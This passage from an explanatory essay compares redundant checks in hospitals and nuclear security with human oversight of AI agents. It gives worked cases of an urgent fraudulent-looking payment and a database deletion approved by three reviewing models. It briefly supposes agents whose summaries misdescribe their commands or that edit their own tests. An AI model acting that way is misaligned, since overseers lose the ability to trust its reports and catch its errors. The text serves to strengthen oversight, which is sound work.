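The gain was also smaller than two independent checks should produce. If one nurse misses 34% of errors, a pair should miss only about 11% and catch 89%, provided that both work as carefully as they would alone and their misses are unrelated. The pairs caught 78%. Social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task, partly explains the gap. Westbrook reports that nurses were 10% less likely to notice a planted error when they worked in pairs than when they worked alone. If that applied to both members of a pair, they would still have caught about 84%. The remaining shortfall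 suggests that some errors were hard for both nurses to see, similar to the correlated errors of AI models.

Westbrook concludes that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double-checks for high-risk medicines and saw no increase in errors over 40 months. ECRI's *Independent Double Checks* defends them as worth the effort if hospitals use them selectively and properly, and cites a 2001 study in which double-checks caught 95% of planted errors. The two positions overlap, since neither favours checking everything twice.

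Independent checks are hard to maintain on real wards. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip double-checks, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. It also warns that a record of a completed check does not prove that the check was independent. Similarly, two signatures on a payment form do not prove that the signers checked the payment independently.

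A finance department could apply this research by requiring a second check only for unusual payments and not telling the second approver what the first concluded. The second approver would look up the supplier's account number and write it down, instead of being asked whether the number on the form looks right.

### Can another checker make things worse?

In 2004, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards to nuclear facilities could make them less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists three reasons from Sagan's argument. One failure can defeat several guards at once, as when a new guard is working for the attackers (common-mode error). Guards may leave the work to each other (social shirking). An organisation that feels well protected may take more risks (overcompensation). Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation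 supported two of the three.

The effect of shirking depends on how quickly people slacken as more guards are added. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) examines Sagan's illustration, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. It compares this with milder assumptions, in which each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. The table below shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming that guards succeed or fail independently.

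| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition reduces effectiveness by 15% | Each addition reduces effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in every column. Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third does slight harm, and six guards are useless because each has stopped trying. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which assumption was right, but thought a total collapse implausible because so many facilities employ large guard forces.

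The nurses' 10% decline falls between the two milder assumptions. This suggests a second approver is usually worth having despite some shirking, but nurses in a two-hour simulation may have tried harder than people who approve payments all year. Common-mode error is the bigger worry for simulated consensus, because ten diligent approvers who all trust the same forged document will all approve the payment.

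### Checks for people who oversee AI agents

Overseers can keep their judgment separate by recording their own answer before they see the models' verdicts. Doing this greatly reduced conformity in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, but in the Japanese prediction experiment many people switched to the advisers' answer after giving their own. Recording an answer may not stop an overseer from giving in, but it does leave a record of the disagreement, which a company could use to send the case to someone else. This check takes a lot of work, because the overseer has to do a full review to have an answer worth recording. With forty proposals waiting, most people would type "approve" and move on, so companies should reserve it for actions that are hard to reverse.

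An easier option is to hide the number of models that agree until the overseer has looked at the proposal. Lee and Lee suggest delaying the display of agreement, or asking for a brief reflection or a written reason when people's confidence is rising fast. They did not test these measures, and they acknowledge that the extra steps add to people's workload. Hiding the count permanently would waste information, since unanimous answers are more often right than divided ones. If the interface displayed only disagreements, overseers would soon learn that a blank space means everyone approved.

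Lee and Lee also recommend showing whether the models share tools, memory or sources, and pointing out when they reuse the same evidence. An overseer would learn more from a label such as "all three reviewers read only the agent's summary" than from three green ticks. Such labels may help, since drawing attention to the overlap helped Enke and Zimmermann's participants, but readers of the articles about Japan's economy were persuaded by a repeated source even when they could identify it. Labels also cover only the sharing that the system can trace, such as a common document, and would miss a misconception that three models picked up from similar training data.

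Using models from different developers reduced shared mistakes only slightly at best in Gorbett and colleagues' tests. A mixed panel also costs more and may require sending confidential data to several companies. Before paying for one, a company could test the models on past cases with known outcomes and calculate the panel's effective number of votes. A varied panel is useful mainly because its members sometimes disagree, and even one dissenting AI made people more likely to keep a correct answer. Telling one model always to object would be a poor substitute because overseers would learn to ignore it.

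Lee and Lee also propose letting agents change their view only in response to outside evidence, and not merely because other agents disagree. This would keep the reviewers' opinions separate, but it would also stop a model from changing its view when another finds a real mistake and can't point to outside evidence of it.

Running a test or reading raw logs is usually better than asking for another opinion, because the result depends on what the system does. A simple program caught the defective network dossiers that two AI verifiers had accepted. But an agent that can write or edit the tests controls the evidence, and a log is independent only if the system records it automatically. Tests find only the faults someone thought to test for, and they take time to write. Raw logs can run to thousands of lines, so an overseer needs to know what to look for before opening them.

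None of these measures shows whether overseers are still paying attention. A company can find out by planting known errors among the proposals, as Anthropic did in its coding study. Hospitals also plant hazards in simulations. In one, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, the typical participant found or avoided six of eight problems but completed only one of the seven steps of the double-check. Judged only by the errors they caught, these participants would have seemed fairly careful.

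Bunn describes a weakness of such exercises at nuclear sites, where guards always know when an attack is a mock one. He still thought them very valuable for finding faults, and recommended that people outside the guard force design them when the aim is to measure shirking. For the same reason, overseers of AI agents should not know which proposals are planted, and the system must block a planted action if someone approves it.

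A small test with planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how well an overseer detects errors. An overseer who catches 18 of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, and they take attention away from real proposals. If they are too frequent, an overseer may dismiss a real danger as another test.

### An urgent transfer endorsed on a call

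The hypothetical clerk has just left a video call in which five apparent colleagues supported a $400,000 payment to an unfamiliar supplier, due by the end of the day. The clerk should confirm that nobody has recently changed the finance director's entry in the company directory, then call the number listed there. The clerk should not use a number from the email, the invitation or the meeting's chat.

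The clerk should ask "What payment have you requested today?" and let the director supply the amount and the recipient. If the clerk asks "Did you request $400,000 for this supplier?", a busy director might say yes by mistake. If the director heard about the deal from someone else, such as a lawyer, the clerk should call that person too, through their firm's main switchboard.

A genuine director can still be wrong about the bank account, so the purchasing department should confirm it with the supplier, using contact details obtained before the request arrived. If nobody at the company has dealt with the supplier before, the payment should wait until someone independently confirms that the supplier exists and is owed the money. A second approver who was not on the call should then examine the original email and the contract without hearing the clerk's conclusion.

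The clerk should stop the payment if the director did not request it, if the amount or account differs, or if anyone says that the second approver must not know about it. If the director can't be reached, the clerk should hold the payment, no matter how many colleagues have endorsed it. These checks might take an hour, or a day if people are travelling, and the company has to accept that they will occasionally delay a real deal. If the money has already gone, the clerk should call the bank first.

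### A database change that three models approved

An agent proposes to delete 1,200 duplicate customer records from a company's live database. Three reviewing models have read its summary and approved. The way to check the proposal is to run the deletion on a recent copy of the database and compare the copy before and after. The overseer or a colleague should write the comparison queries, and the agent should not be able to edit them.

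Before running the trial, the overseer writes down what a correct result would be. Exactly 1,200 records should disappear from the customer table. No order or unpaid invoice should lose its customer, and no other table should change. The overseer also reads the command, since its summary may mention only duplicates when the command deletes every customer without a recent purchase.

Any departure from the written expectations, even one that looks harmless, should stop the change. If 1,240 records disappear when 1,200 were expected, the overseer should reject the proposal and find out what the other 40 were. The overseer should not ask the three reviewers whether the difference matters, because those models have already missed it.

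The counts can all be right even if some of the deleted records belonged to different people with the same name. The overseer can check for this by taking 60 of the 1,200 at random and comparing each with the record that would remain. If 5% of the deletions were mistaken, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. The overseer should stop the change if the sample contains any. A few dozen customers' records could still be wrongly deleted even if the sample has no mistakes, so the overseer should also confirm that the company can restore the records from a backup by restoring some of them.

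The trial might take half an hour, and the company has to protect the copy as carefully as the original because it contains the same customer data. The trial also can't show whether anyone wanted the duplicates removed, so the overseer has to ask the person responsible for the data, without going through the agent.
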